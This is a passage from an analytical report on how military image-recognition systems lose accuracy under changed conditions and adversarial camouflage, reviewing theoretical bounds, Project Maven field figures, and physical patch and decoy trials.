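Redko and colleagues describe a construction that shows the less obvious case, how λ can be large. In a military version, engineers classify vehicles by comparing one reading with a cut-off. All their training examples are decoys, with readings of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and all the vehicles they meet later are tanks, with readings of 2, 4, 6 and so on. No reading has two different labels, so covariate shift holds. The two sets interleave so finely that no pair of cut-offs can separate them, and D is close to zero. Yet a cut-off that is right about every decoy can be wrong about nearly every tank. Real vehicles would never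 produce such neatly alternating readings, but the example shows that a classifier can fail completely even when the new pictures closely resemble the old ones by this measure.

Another theorem concerns engineers who have no pictures from the new source. Suppose a thermal sensor compares an object's temperature with that of the ground. A tank with its engine running is warmer than the ground, a tank left out overnight is colder, and a rock is the same temperature. The training data contain all three in equal numbers, but the new data will contain rocks and only one of the two sorts of tank. A rule with a single cut-off can separate warm tanks from rocks, or cold tanks from rocks, but not both. More training data cannot help the engineers choose between these rules, but a few unlabelled readings from the new source would be enough.

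This limit depends on the class of rules. A rule that flagged anything warmer or colder than the ground would classify all three objects correctly. The theorem applies when a constraint, such as a small processor or an approved design, confines engineers to a class of rules that cannot handle every condition at once.

Engineers often try to correct for covariate shift by reweighting, which means counting a training picture more heavily if it resembles the new conditions. Redko and colleagues show how unreliable this can be. In one of their examples, the rule learned without reweighting is wrong about every new input, and reweighting removes nearly all the errors. After a small change to the labels, the rule learned without reweighting makes no errors on the new inputs, and the reweighted rule gets almost all of them wrong.

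### What later work recovers

These theorems describe the worst case. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, point out that many large models do well on data quite unlike their training data, where a bound based on divergence guarantees little. In place of the divergence, they assume that at least one way of summarising the pictures keeps all the information needed to classify them and also places new pictures close to training pictures with the same label. They then ask what data an engineer would need to find that summary.

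Suppose the detector could use either the vehicle's outline or the ground around it. If the ground is a poor guide even in summer, the summer pictures are enough to rule it out. If instead every tank in the training set stood on grass and every lorry on tarmac, both cues work perfectly in summer. Unlabelled winter pictures can then be used to choose between them, because snow resembles neither grass nor tarmac, while the outlines still match those in the training set. If the army moves to a place where tanks use the roads and lorries park in fields, both cues look familiar but lead to opposite answers. Labelled pictures from the new place are then needed to tell which cue to trust, though a few may be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove their guarantees for large samples, and all of the guarantees assume that a suitable summary exists.

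Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep the idea of a worst case but look for it only among simple rules. They leave the detector as it is and train a second model, the critic, to agree with it on the old pictures and disagree with it on the new ones. The critic stands for a possible truth. If its labels were the correct ones, the detector's error would rise by roughly the difference between the two rates of disagreement. The bound is therefore

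R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + (disagreement on Q − disagreement on P) + a sampling term.

Suppose the critic disagrees with the tank detector on 5% of summer pictures and 25% of winter ones, a difference of 20 points. With 5,000 labelled summer pictures and 5,000 unlabelled winter ones, the sampling term is about 4 points at 95% confidence. Adding both to the detector's 6% summer error gives a winter error of at most 30%. The older bound would have given no guarantee with the same number of pictures.

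The bound holds only if the true labels are no worse for the detector than the critic's labels. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, sampling error aside, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, but it is easier to judge, and they support it with experiments. On a range of civilian image collections, including one of satellite pictures, the bound held in nearly every case, even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%. Earlier methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data did well on average but usually overestimated it, most of all where accuracy had fallen furthest.

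The reasoning behind the assumption has a weak point for a military user. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the truth is fixed and that nobody chose it to make this particular detector fail, but an enemy who designs decoys is trying to make it fail.

Another approach is testable learning with distribution shift, in which an algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new source. It either returns a model with a guarantee or rejects the new data. If the new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, it must accept them with high probability.

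Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. Their networks predict a number, such as the range to a vehicle, where earlier algorithms had handled only classification. The algorithm computes features from both sets of inputs and compares how those features vary together. If the patterns differ too much, it rejects. If it accepts, the model's error on the new source is at most

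opt + λ + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error that any model in the class can reach, λ is again the best joint error, and ε is a small tolerance.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume nothing about the new inputs, but they require that extreme values be rare in the training inputs and that the labels in both sources have some limit on their size. They prove that a limit on the new labels is unavoidable. Running time is another restriction. For bounded training data, it stays manageable for networks with one hidden layer of a common type, but the guaranteed time grows steeply for deeper networks, and the image detectors that armed forces use are much deeper.

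*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the error guarantee for classifiers. The standard guarantee, opt + λ + ε, is loose even when the data have not changed. In that case λ is twice opt, so if the best model in the class has an error of 6%, the guaranteed limit is about 18%. Stavropoulos accepts a model only if, for every candidate rule in the class, the model's rate of disagreement with that rule on the new inputs is at most the rule's training error plus ε. Engineers can check this without any new labels. This reduces the guarantee to λ + ε, or about 12% in the same example.

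The same work proves that such guarantees can require a lot of computation. For linear rules on *d* measurements that follow a bell curve, every method in a broad family that includes gradient descent needs computation that grows at least as fast as *d* raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. Halving the tolerance ε therefore roughly squares this minimum.

Both results still depend on λ, which, as Stavropoulos notes, nobody can generally estimate without labels from the new source. In the example of the captured tanks, the pictures have not changed, so an algorithm of this kind has to accept them. No model can be right about the same picture both before and after the capture, so λ is large, and the guarantee holds even though the detector labels enemy tanks as friendly.

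The algorithm may also reject a harmless change, such as longer shadows, and leave a drone crew without a detector, because it is only required to accept when the inputs have not changed at all. A later section covers the related problem of recognising a single unfamiliar picture.

### Measured losses

Armed forces seldom publish how much accuracy their systems lose when conditions change, and the best-known figures come from speeches and interviews. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had performed well when one sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then switched to another sensor and had the program look for several missiles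 from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence implied a 90% success rate.

The loss of accuracy was clearly large, but its cause is uncertain. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. Testing all eight combinations of old and new conditions would have separated their effects. Simpson blamed the training data, and his "maybe about" suggests a recollection more than a formal result. The report does not give the number of images or the accuracy before the change. The trial is weak evidence about today's systems, but it is a clear example of a model whose confidence stayed high after its accuracy fell sharply.

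Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, has a longer record. Its early figures appear to conflict but could both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm in the field identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. Lawfare, drawing on a 2026 history of the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong. If software correctly identifies 80 of 100 vehicles but also flags 200 rocks and clouds as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, yet most of its detections are false. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the early software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan the following year, trees as people.

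The clearest case of covariate shift came when Maven moved to a new country. According to the review, its models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson put the Philippine figure at 30% or lower and added that the objects were different too, so at least two things had again changed.

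In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell tanks that had lost their turrets from working ones, so they could not assess battle damage, and a force might waste another missile on a wreck. Manson says detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. She does not say how the scorers counted false detections or how many images they used. The Afghan, Philippine and Ukrainian figures all come from her reporting, so the interview and the review count as one line of evidence.

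Another figure from the book shows how class frequencies matter in the field. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, a search of an area 20 kilometres by 20 would yield 4,000 false detections. If the area held 100 real targets and the software found every one, only about 2% of its detections would be right, and analysts would have to reject the rest.

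Sensors also cause losses. Manson told The Wire China that on boats with a single camera, one drop of ocean spray can interrupt the tracking of other vessels. More lenses would help, so the problem is partly one of boat design. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish dissertation, reports that models for underwater sonar imagery failed because the sensor data were poor. It concludes from six studies that data hold back military AI more than algorithms do.

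### Synthetic pictures

Photographing every target in every condition would be safest, but there are too many conditions. Four seasons, three times of day, five heights, eight viewing directions, four terrains and three sensors make 5,760 combinations. At 100 pictures each, that is 576,000 labelled pictures, not counting camouflage or smoke. Missile launchers are also harder to photograph than pedestrians, as Defense One points out, and armed forces often have plenty of pictures from overhead but few from other angles. Researchers have therefore turned to synthetic training data, which are artificial pictures based on real ones.

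For synthetic pictures, P in the bound is the software that draws them and Q is the camera. The detector's error on real pictures may exceed its error on synthetic ones by as much as D + λ, and D may be large if a classifier can easily tell the two kinds apart. A high score on synthetic pictures is therefore weak evidence of real performance until someone has tested the detector on real ones.

AFRL (2023), the research laboratory of the US Air Force, says synthetic or scale-model data is also necessary for understanding how changes in one or more operating conditions affect performance, because there are so many possible conditions. For example, software can draw the same tank twice, changing only the position of the sun. If the detector finds the tank in one image and misses it in the other, the angle of the light may matter, and engineers can plan a real flight to check. This use demands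 less realism than training does, because engineers only need to find out which conditions affect the detector, not its exact error rate.

### Is shift a passing problem?

Much of this evidence is several years old, and two developments could make data shift less serious. Very large models are trained on such varied pictures that fewer of the conditions they meet in use differ from their training data, and engineers can retrain a model when conditions change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that large models often transfer well. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that a simple rule can classify accurately after a shift using the features existing networks have already learned, if someone can find the right rule. Finding one usually takes far fewer labelled pictures than training a whole network.

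Maven's recovery in Ukraine supports the case for retraining. The team collected more satellite imagery, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain their algorithms, after which the scores began to rise. Much of the original loss was therefore a weakness rather than a fundamental limit. The Pentagon has since put the wider system, Maven Smart System, into much heavier use. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, and estimates that it now has about 80,000 users. Heavy use does not show that the system is accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat the scores from the snow in Ukraine as a description of the present system.

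Retraining needs labelled pictures from the new conditions. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who worked inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the pictures. The American agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Data from past missions may not have been kept. When the team wanted to build an algorithm to hunt submarines, it found that the hard drives on submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after every mission.

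Redko and colleagues describe a bound for training on a mixture of old and new pictures. By that bound, engineers should drop the old pictures once they have V/A² labelled new ones, where V is the VC dimension and A is the sum of D, the sampling penalty on D, and λ. For a linear rule on 100 measurements and an A of 0.25, that is about 1,600 new pictures. If the old and new pictures are more alike and A is 0.1, it is about 10,000, because the old pictures stay useful for longer. These numbers come from minimising an upper bound, so they are only a guide.

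An army could also keep separate models for desert, jungle and snow. Redko and colleagues cite a proof that a fixed weighted average of such models can be wrong half the time on a mixture of terrains, even if each model is perfect on its own terrain. Giving each model more weight on pictures that are likely to come from its terrain avoids this problem. If every model's error on its own terrain is at most ε, the combination's error on any mixture of those terrains is then also at most ε. This guarantee requires good estimates of which terrain each picture is likely to come from, and it does not cover terrains for which the army has no model.

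Even successful retraining leaves a gap during which the outdated model is still in use. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every 60 days, and the army needs 20 days to collect pictures, label them, retrain the model and test it again. If the detector's error is 20% during the gap and 9% afterwards, it averages about 13%. An operator who relies on that average will seriously underestimate the error for a third of the time. The gap is also likely to come when an updated model is needed most. Manson argues that algorithms adjusted to the terrain and to the enemy's weapons matter most in the opening days of a war, which is when an army has the fewest pictures of either. Faster labelling by AI would shorten the delay, though a labelling model can also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions.

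Even larger, more accurate models can raise mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose a better detector still finds 90% of tanks but cuts the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%. On a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is a tank, about 31% of the vehicles it flags are tanks. The old detector achieves about the same share on a road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank.

The most recent evidence is mixed. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels so that it would have trained algorithms before any conflict over Taiwan. It has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson also reports that accuracy at sea is still unsatisfactory, despite an enormous amount of data. Collecting pictures early can remove the delay for ships that are already afloat and in view, but the delay for anything the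 enemy has kept hidden starts only when it first appears.

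## Adversarial input: theoretical bounds and physical trials

Weather changes a detector's input without regard to how the detector works. An enemy can look for the particular change that makes a particular detector fail, so an average over likely conditions may understate the danger. Robust error is stricter, because it counts any successful change within the attacker's budget, ε:

R_ε(f) = probability that f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ within distance ε of x.

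When ε is zero, the robust error equals the ordinary error. In research on images, a common budget lets the attacker change the brightness of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, a change people can hardly see. In a patch attack, the budget instead lets the attacker change the pixels in one small area by any amount, but none elsewhere.

The definition assumes that altering the picture does not change its correct label. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, instead compare the model's answer with the correct label of the altered picture. The two definitions agree as long as the permitted changes are too small to turn a picture of a lorry into one of a tank.

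Robust error also assumes that the attacker finds the worst change, and a real attacker's chance of doing so depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model's design and parameters and can calculate which changes harm it most. In a black-box attack, they have neither, so they may design the change against a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. An enemy who captures a drone may gain white-box access to its model. If black-box attacks on a model fail, its robust error may still be high, because the attackers may not have found the changes that work.

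### One measurement and a growing budget

Suppose the detector that measures only engine heat still faces equal numbers of lorries and tanks, but their temperatures of 40 and 60 degrees are now only averages. The readings vary around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The best threshold, 50 degrees, is two standard deviations from each average. About 2.3% of each bell curve lies on the wrong side of it, so the ordinary error is 2.3%.

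If the enemy can shift any reading by up to 5 degrees, they can warm a lorry from 46 to 51 or cool a tank from 54 to 49. Every vehicle within 5 degrees of the threshold can then be misclassified, and the margin falls from two standard deviations to one.

| Permitted shift | In standard deviations | Lowest possible robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0 | 2.3% |
| 2.5 degrees | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 5 degrees | 1 | 15.9% |
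| 7.5 degrees | 1.5 | 30.9% |
| 10 degrees | 2 | 50% |

The threshold at 50 degrees has a robust error of 15.9%, and no other rule that uses this reading can do better. Suppose the enemy warms every lorry by 5 degrees and cools every tank by 5. The average readings are then 45 and 55 degrees, and the best possible rule for separating the two distributions is wrong 15.9% of the time. An enemy who adapts to the rule can cause at least this much error.

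With more than one sensor, the best rule can depend on how far an enemy can shift the readings. Suppose the army adds a radar that, used alone, is wrong 10% of the time but that a heater cannot affect. Without an enemy, the heat reading is more accurate. Against an enemy who can shift the heat by 10 degrees, using only the radar reduces the robust error from 50% to 10%. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, warns against confusing the lowest robust error any classifier can reach with the robust error of the classifier that is best when nobody attacks.

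### Bounds that cover every classifier

Real images contain thousands of pixel values, and nobody knows their probability distribution. Researchers have two general methods for setting a lower bound on robust error that holds for every classifier.

**Concentration of measure** is a property of many high-dimensional spaces. Most of an ordinary room is far from any given small corner, but in a space with one dimension for each pixel, a set holding only 1% of the pictures may lie close to almost all the others. If a detector misclassifies 1% of pictures, an attacker may therefore need only a small change to turn most of the pictures it gets right into ones it gets wrong.

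Let h(α, ε) be the smallest share of pictures that can lie inside or within distance ε of a set holding at least a share α of them. The theorem is

R_ε(f) ≥ h(R(f), ε).

Mathematicians know the exact value of h when the measurements follow independent bell curves of equal width. Then a detector with an ordinary error of 1% has a robust error of at least 50% if the attacker can move an input by a total of 2.3 standard deviations, and at least 99% at 4.7. With 10,000 measurements, a typical input lies about 100 standard deviations from the centre, so even the larger move is less than 5% of that distance. Photographs do not follow such simple curves, and for a detector that never errs, the theorem gives a lower bound of zero on robust error.

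**Optimal transport** is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. It gives a floor even when the ordinary error is zero. Imagine pairing pictures of tanks with pictures of lorries. A pair is confusable if the enemy can alter both pictures, each within the budget, until they are identical. The detector has to give identical pictures the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. If the best possible pairing makes a share *m* of all the pictures confusable, then for every classifier

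R_ε(f) ≥ m/2.

With 100 tanks, 100 lorries and 30 confusable pairs, for example, every detector can be made to err on at least 30 of the 200 pictures, or 15%. In the engine example, a shift of 5 degrees makes about 32% of the readings confusable, which gives a minimum error rate of 15.9%. Dohmatob, extending earlier work by Bhagoji and others, shows that a standard matching algorithm can find the best pairing in a finite collection. Two photographs of different vehicles usually differ by far more than a few steps of brightness, so a collection may contain few confusable pairs. A minimum error rate near zero leaves open whether anybody can build a robust detector, because this argument can only rule one out.

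### What the 2019 measurement found

Mahloujifar and colleagues asked how far concentration could explain the weakness of real models. They used standard image collections, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

The researchers searched for a set of hypothetical mistakes about as large as the set a leading model actually made. To help an attacker as little as possible, the set needed to have few other images near it. Their program covered the densest clusters of images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as mistakes, and counted the test images close enough to that region for an attacker to move them into it.

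On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps in 255 allowed, this gave a robust error of about 29%. A leading model trained to resist attack, with a similar ordinary error, had a robust error of about 53%. On MNIST, with larger changes allowed, the two figures were much closer, at about 8% and 11%. The CIFAR-10 estimate also depended on ordinary error. If a model misclassified only 6% of unaltered pictures, its robust error could be as low as about 18%.

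The region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found exists, so the true floor from concentration cannot be higher than 29%, apart from sampling error. At least 24 of the model's 53 percentage points need another explanation. Better models may be possible, or something other than concentration may prevent training from finding them. The measurement does not show which is true, because they found a convenient set of mistakes but not a classifier that makes them. They say that learning such a classifier might be very difficult or even infeasible.

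Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that bounds based on concentration may assume an unrealistic set of errors, because concentration ignores labels. If two classes form two bell-curve clusters, the errors that help an attacker least lie at the far edge of one cluster, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real models tend instead to err on images that people also find ambiguous.

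To measure this ambiguity, Zhang and Evans used a version of CIFAR-10 in which many people had labelled each test picture. They calculated a picture's label uncertainty by subtracting the share of people who chose the official label from one, then adding the largest share who chose any other label. If seven of ten analysts choose the official label "tank" and three choose "lorry", the uncertainty is 0.6. When they required a hypothetical classifier's mistakes to fall on pictures about as uncertain as those leading models get wrong, the best achievable robustness fell well below the earlier estimates, which explains more of the gap. But a future model might make different mistakes, so their figure is not a limit on every possible classifier.

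### Stable networks that training may not find

In 2021, Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen and Verner Vlačić gave a mathematical reason why training might fail to find a robust network even if one exists. They constructed classification problems that some networks solve accurately and stably, meaning that tiny changes to the input do not alter the answer. They then proved that training a network of any fixed architecture on these problems produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable. The accurate and stable networks must vary in size with the input, which a fixed architecture rules out.

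Suppose, for example, that a vehicle's outline is a stable but complicated guide to its type, and that every picture of a tank has one corner pixel that is very slightly brighter. A small network may be unable to represent the outlines but can score perfectly by using the pixel. An attacker can then change its answer by slightly dimming that pixel. A larger network that used the outline would resist this attack, but training cannot give the small network the capacity to do the same.

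A stronger result in the same work is that, for some standard training objectives, a network that nearly minimises the objective exists, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can find it with probability better than one half. This is because computers read numbers to a finite number of digits, and two training sets can agree on every digit the algorithm has read yet require very different networks. In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Hansen published related limits on computing networks that reconstruct images. In some of their problems, an algorithm can find a stable network accurate to a given number of digits but not one accurate to one more digit, although that network also exists.

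These theorems show that enough training will not always make a fixed design stable. Their proofs use problems built for the purpose, so they do not show that detecting tanks is one of the difficult problems. They also leave open whether changing the architecture or adding a sensor would help. A supplier who cites them to argue that a particular detector cannot improve would still have to show that they apply to that detector's task.

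### Whether larger models resist attack better

Scale improves adversarial robustness, but unevenly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They drew geometric patterns over the test pictures, inserted other objects, and changed the colours, quality or artistic style. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of pictures that a model classified correctly before the changes but incorrectly after them.

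The attack success rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and about 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. If the trend for data alone continued, reducing the rate to 10% would take about 250 trillion images. The best model tested, DINOv2-G, reached 10.3% with a training dataset that was a small fraction of the size of the largest, so the choice of images and the training method also matter. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

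These attacks did not use knowledge of the models, so the rates are not robust errors. A white-box attacker, who has that knowledge, could do more damage. Adversarial training, in which engineers attack a model during training and teach it the correct answers, helped against familiar attacks. Models trained on one set of geometric masks coped with masks of new shapes but not new colours.

Zimmerli and colleagues also cite work on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under white-box attack rises with model size and data but levels off near 90%. Part of the remaining error comes from altered images that also fool people. If people can no longer identify the object, the attack has arguably changed the correct answer, and scoring the model as wrong overstates its weakness.

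Letting a model reason for longer before it answers is another form of scale. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on o1-v, an early OpenAI reasoning model that accepts images. Longer reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks on images only from 46% to 39%, although it had worked much better against many attacks in text. The paper's own experiments suggest that this is because a model has to interpret the altered picture well enough to reason about it. Extra computation mainly helped models already trained to resist attack. In one test of models that answer questions about pictures, accuracy under attack was zero for an ordinary model, 23% for one with a hardened image encoder, and 61% for one with adversarial training throughout.

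Those models are now old, but newer object detectors have the same weakness. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested patterns designed against one detector, YOLOv10b, on other YOLO models from versions 9 to 12. The patterns lowered average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and outlines objects, by a mean of about 0.37. A large version 9 model lost only 0.18, a small version 12 model 0.27, and a small version 10 model 0.51. Later releases were therefore not always more robust, though it is hard to compare models of different sizes because some of the smallest detected fewer people to begin with.

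### Printed patterns seen from the air

An attacker in the field usually cannot edit a drone's camera images but can put a pattern on a vehicle. Printing, distance, light and the angle of view all alter that pattern before it reaches the detector.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues tested printed patches on three cars. They trained a common detector, YOLOv3, on overhead pictures and designed the patches with full knowledge of the detector. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The patch was either a panel on the car's roof or strips laid on the ground around the car. For each car, they divided the detector's average confidence score with the patch by its average score without one.

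From the building, the roof panel reduced the scores to between 20% and 34% of their usual level, in sun and shade and whether the car was parked or moving. The strips reduced them to 43% for a grey car and 75% for a white one. From the drone, the roof panel reduced the scores to between 21% (a blue car in the shade) and 75% (a white car in the sun).

The patches clearly affected this detector, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues designed each patch using pictures of the place where they would test it. Their several thousand frames showed only three cars, so the frames were far from independent. They did not film the cars with plain panels of the same size, so their outdoor results cannot separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the roof.

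In simulation, the strips had done better than the roof panel, reducing the scores on pictures of the same street by 81% on average, compared with 71% for the panel. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the simulation and got the same order, with reductions of 86% and 73%. They suggest that the roof panel did better outdoors because it moves with the car and stays in view, while small errors in placement or viewpoint disturb the relation between the car and the strips. The outdoor results they report are from Du and colleagues, so the evidence for the reversal comes from a single trial.

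Woo and Lee also measured detection accuracy in simulation, where the detector's mean average precision fell from 56% to 6% with the roof panel and to 7.5% with the strips. By this measure, the roof panel was already slightly more effective before the outdoor trials. Lower confidence scores do not always mean more missed vehicles. If a score falls from 0.95 to 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector still flags the car.

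RAND, an American research organisation, could not reproduce its digital patch attacks outdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes patches designed to cause false detections and draw attention away from real objects nearby. In digital tests, the larger patch reduced one detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02. For the outdoor trial, the team had a drone film a Jeep in the Mojave Desert, mostly from 400 feet, with printed patches attached to the vehicle in some shots and laid along its route in others. Across 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

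The patches did cause false detections in close-up photographs, so printing had not destroyed their effect. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main cause of the failure. In a digital test, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect entirely. One patch covered the equivalent of 48 metres by 48 metres in the satellite pictures used to design it, but the team printed it as a square 1.2 metres across. The trial is good evidence that a patch that works digitally may fail outdoors, but much weaker evidence about whether an attacker who designs for the right scale would succeed. The detectors were also not well matched to the desert, and the team acknowledges that its resources were limited.

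In the most careful of these tests, reported in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) photographed two die-cast toy cars with and without a printed decal, at distances that made them look like full-size vehicles seen from the air. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of heights, the decal never made the detector miss the vehicle. A decal with a true success rate of 13.3% would fail 21 times in a row only 5% of the time, so 13.3% is the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence.

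That limit does not exclude the 12.1% success rate in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. They estimate that it would take about 100 pairs to tell such a rate from zero. They make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

In their simulation, the effect faded quickly with distance. The target was a segmentation model, which labels each pixel instead of drawing a box around the vehicle. From almost directly above, the decal succeeded against 69% of the vehicles at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but against fewer than 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded at any height when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical. Many surveillance drones fly far higher than 63 metres, though a better lens can make up for some of the distance.

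### Camouflage designed for detectors

Brightly coloured patches are easy for people to see, so recent work tries to make the patterns look like ordinary camouflage. In the Fraunhofer study, software arranged a fixed set of camouflage colours into a pattern for the clothes of computer-generated people. The researchers compared this pattern with random ones in the same colours to separate the effect of the design from the effect of wearing camouflage. In the strongest case, average precision was 0.70 with the random pattern and 0.26 with the designed one. Placing the people against other backgrounds did not remove the effect.

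*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reports that the patterns lost most of their effect when their colours changed, and tolerated only small changes even in a single colour. This matters because mud, fading and evening light all change the colour of cloth. The pattern also did little when it was pasted over part of a person instead of covering the clothes, lowering average precision by 0.02 to 0.06. The study had no physical trial, and its targets were people, not vehicles.

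*VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to deceive both drone detectors and human observers from varying heights and angles, and reports that it significantly reduced detection across several detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested printed vehicle models, 180 millimetres long, in front of projected scenes. Every physical sample counted as a success for the attacker, but there were too few images to calculate average precision reliably. With one style of camouflage, success meant only that the detector's scores in the overhead scenes stayed below 0.55, so a detector with a lower threshold might still have flagged some of those vehicles.

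### Decoys, tyres and other cheap deception

An enemy may not need a computer to design the pattern. In Woo and Lee's simulation, random patterns on the roof reduced mean average precision from 56% to 20%. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, a plain grey square succeeded against a segmentation model 8.2% of the time, compared with 12.7% for their designed, printable decal. For the object detectors in the same study, between half and nine-tenths of the decal's apparent success came from the presence of an object of that size, whatever its pattern. Without such a comparison, researchers can easily attribute to the design an effect that a plain tarpaulin would also have.

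The best-known military case of adversarial input is the tyres that Russian crews laid on parked aircraft. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres across the wings and fuselages of long-range bombers at Engels air base. Observers first suggested that the tyres were protection against small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Some missiles compare their camera image with a stored picture of the target, and tyres would break up the outline used for the match.

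No public trial has measured whether tyres on aircraft disrupt automatic recognition. Such a trial would need to test the same missile or detector against aircraft with and without tyres, at realistic ranges. Footage from Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed bombers with tyres on their wings under attack, but human pilots guided many of those drones, so the raid is weak evidence about automatic recognition. The tyres may exploit a gap in the training data that retraining on pictures of aircraft with tyres would close.

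Decoys work differently, because a good one fools people too. Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and the Washington Post reported in August 2022 that, according to Ukrainian officials, the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. That claim came from the side that built the decoys, and nobody can say how many real launchers the missiles would otherwise have hit. Still, a copy that costs far less than a missile can be worth building even if it doesn't often work.

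Suppose an enemy puts 100 decoys among 100 tanks and the detector flags 90 of each. Half of the flagged objects are then decoys. If the decoys look exactly like tanks in the images, adversarial training cannot correct this, because the images contain nothing that distinguishes the two. Another sensor may reveal which vehicles are real, but the enemy can respond by adding heaters and reflectors to the decoys. Each extra sensor therefore makes a convincing decoy more expensive to build, but the enemy may still be able to build one.

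### Is the worst case the right standard?

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the practical threat from adversarial examples may be overstated. They argue that an attack is a serious concern only if the attacker has no easier or more effective method. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could design a patch, but could also knock the sign down. An enemy who has broken into a military network probably has better uses for that access than making small changes to images. On this view, an army that pays for protection against every possible pixel change may neglect simpler deceptions such as nets, smoke and wooden decoy tanks.

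The comparison with people supports the same conclusion. Camouflage and decoys have long deceived human observers, and nobody requires a sentry to be right under the worst possible deception. A standard that no observer can meet cannot help a risk owner choose between a machine and a person. Physical attackers also have to work with limited colours, uncertain viewing angles and little chance to practise against the real detector.

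People and models do not fail on the same pictures. In tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, six volunteers remained more than 93% accurate under geometric masks that badly hurt the performance of most of the models they were compared with. The volunteers had no time limit and only ten kinds of object to choose from, so the test was easier than an operator's work. The result still shows that a machine's failure cannot always be excused on the grounds that people are fooled too.

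Different sentries make partly different mistakes, but every copy of a model has the same parameters, so one input can fool them all. Suppose five drones running the same model pass over a tank and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss is one in 100,000. If the tank carries a pattern that defeats the model from every angle the drones use, all five miss it. The enemy can also spread the cost of developing the pattern over every vehicle that carries it, so a £1 million design costs £1,000 per vehicle for a force of 1,000.

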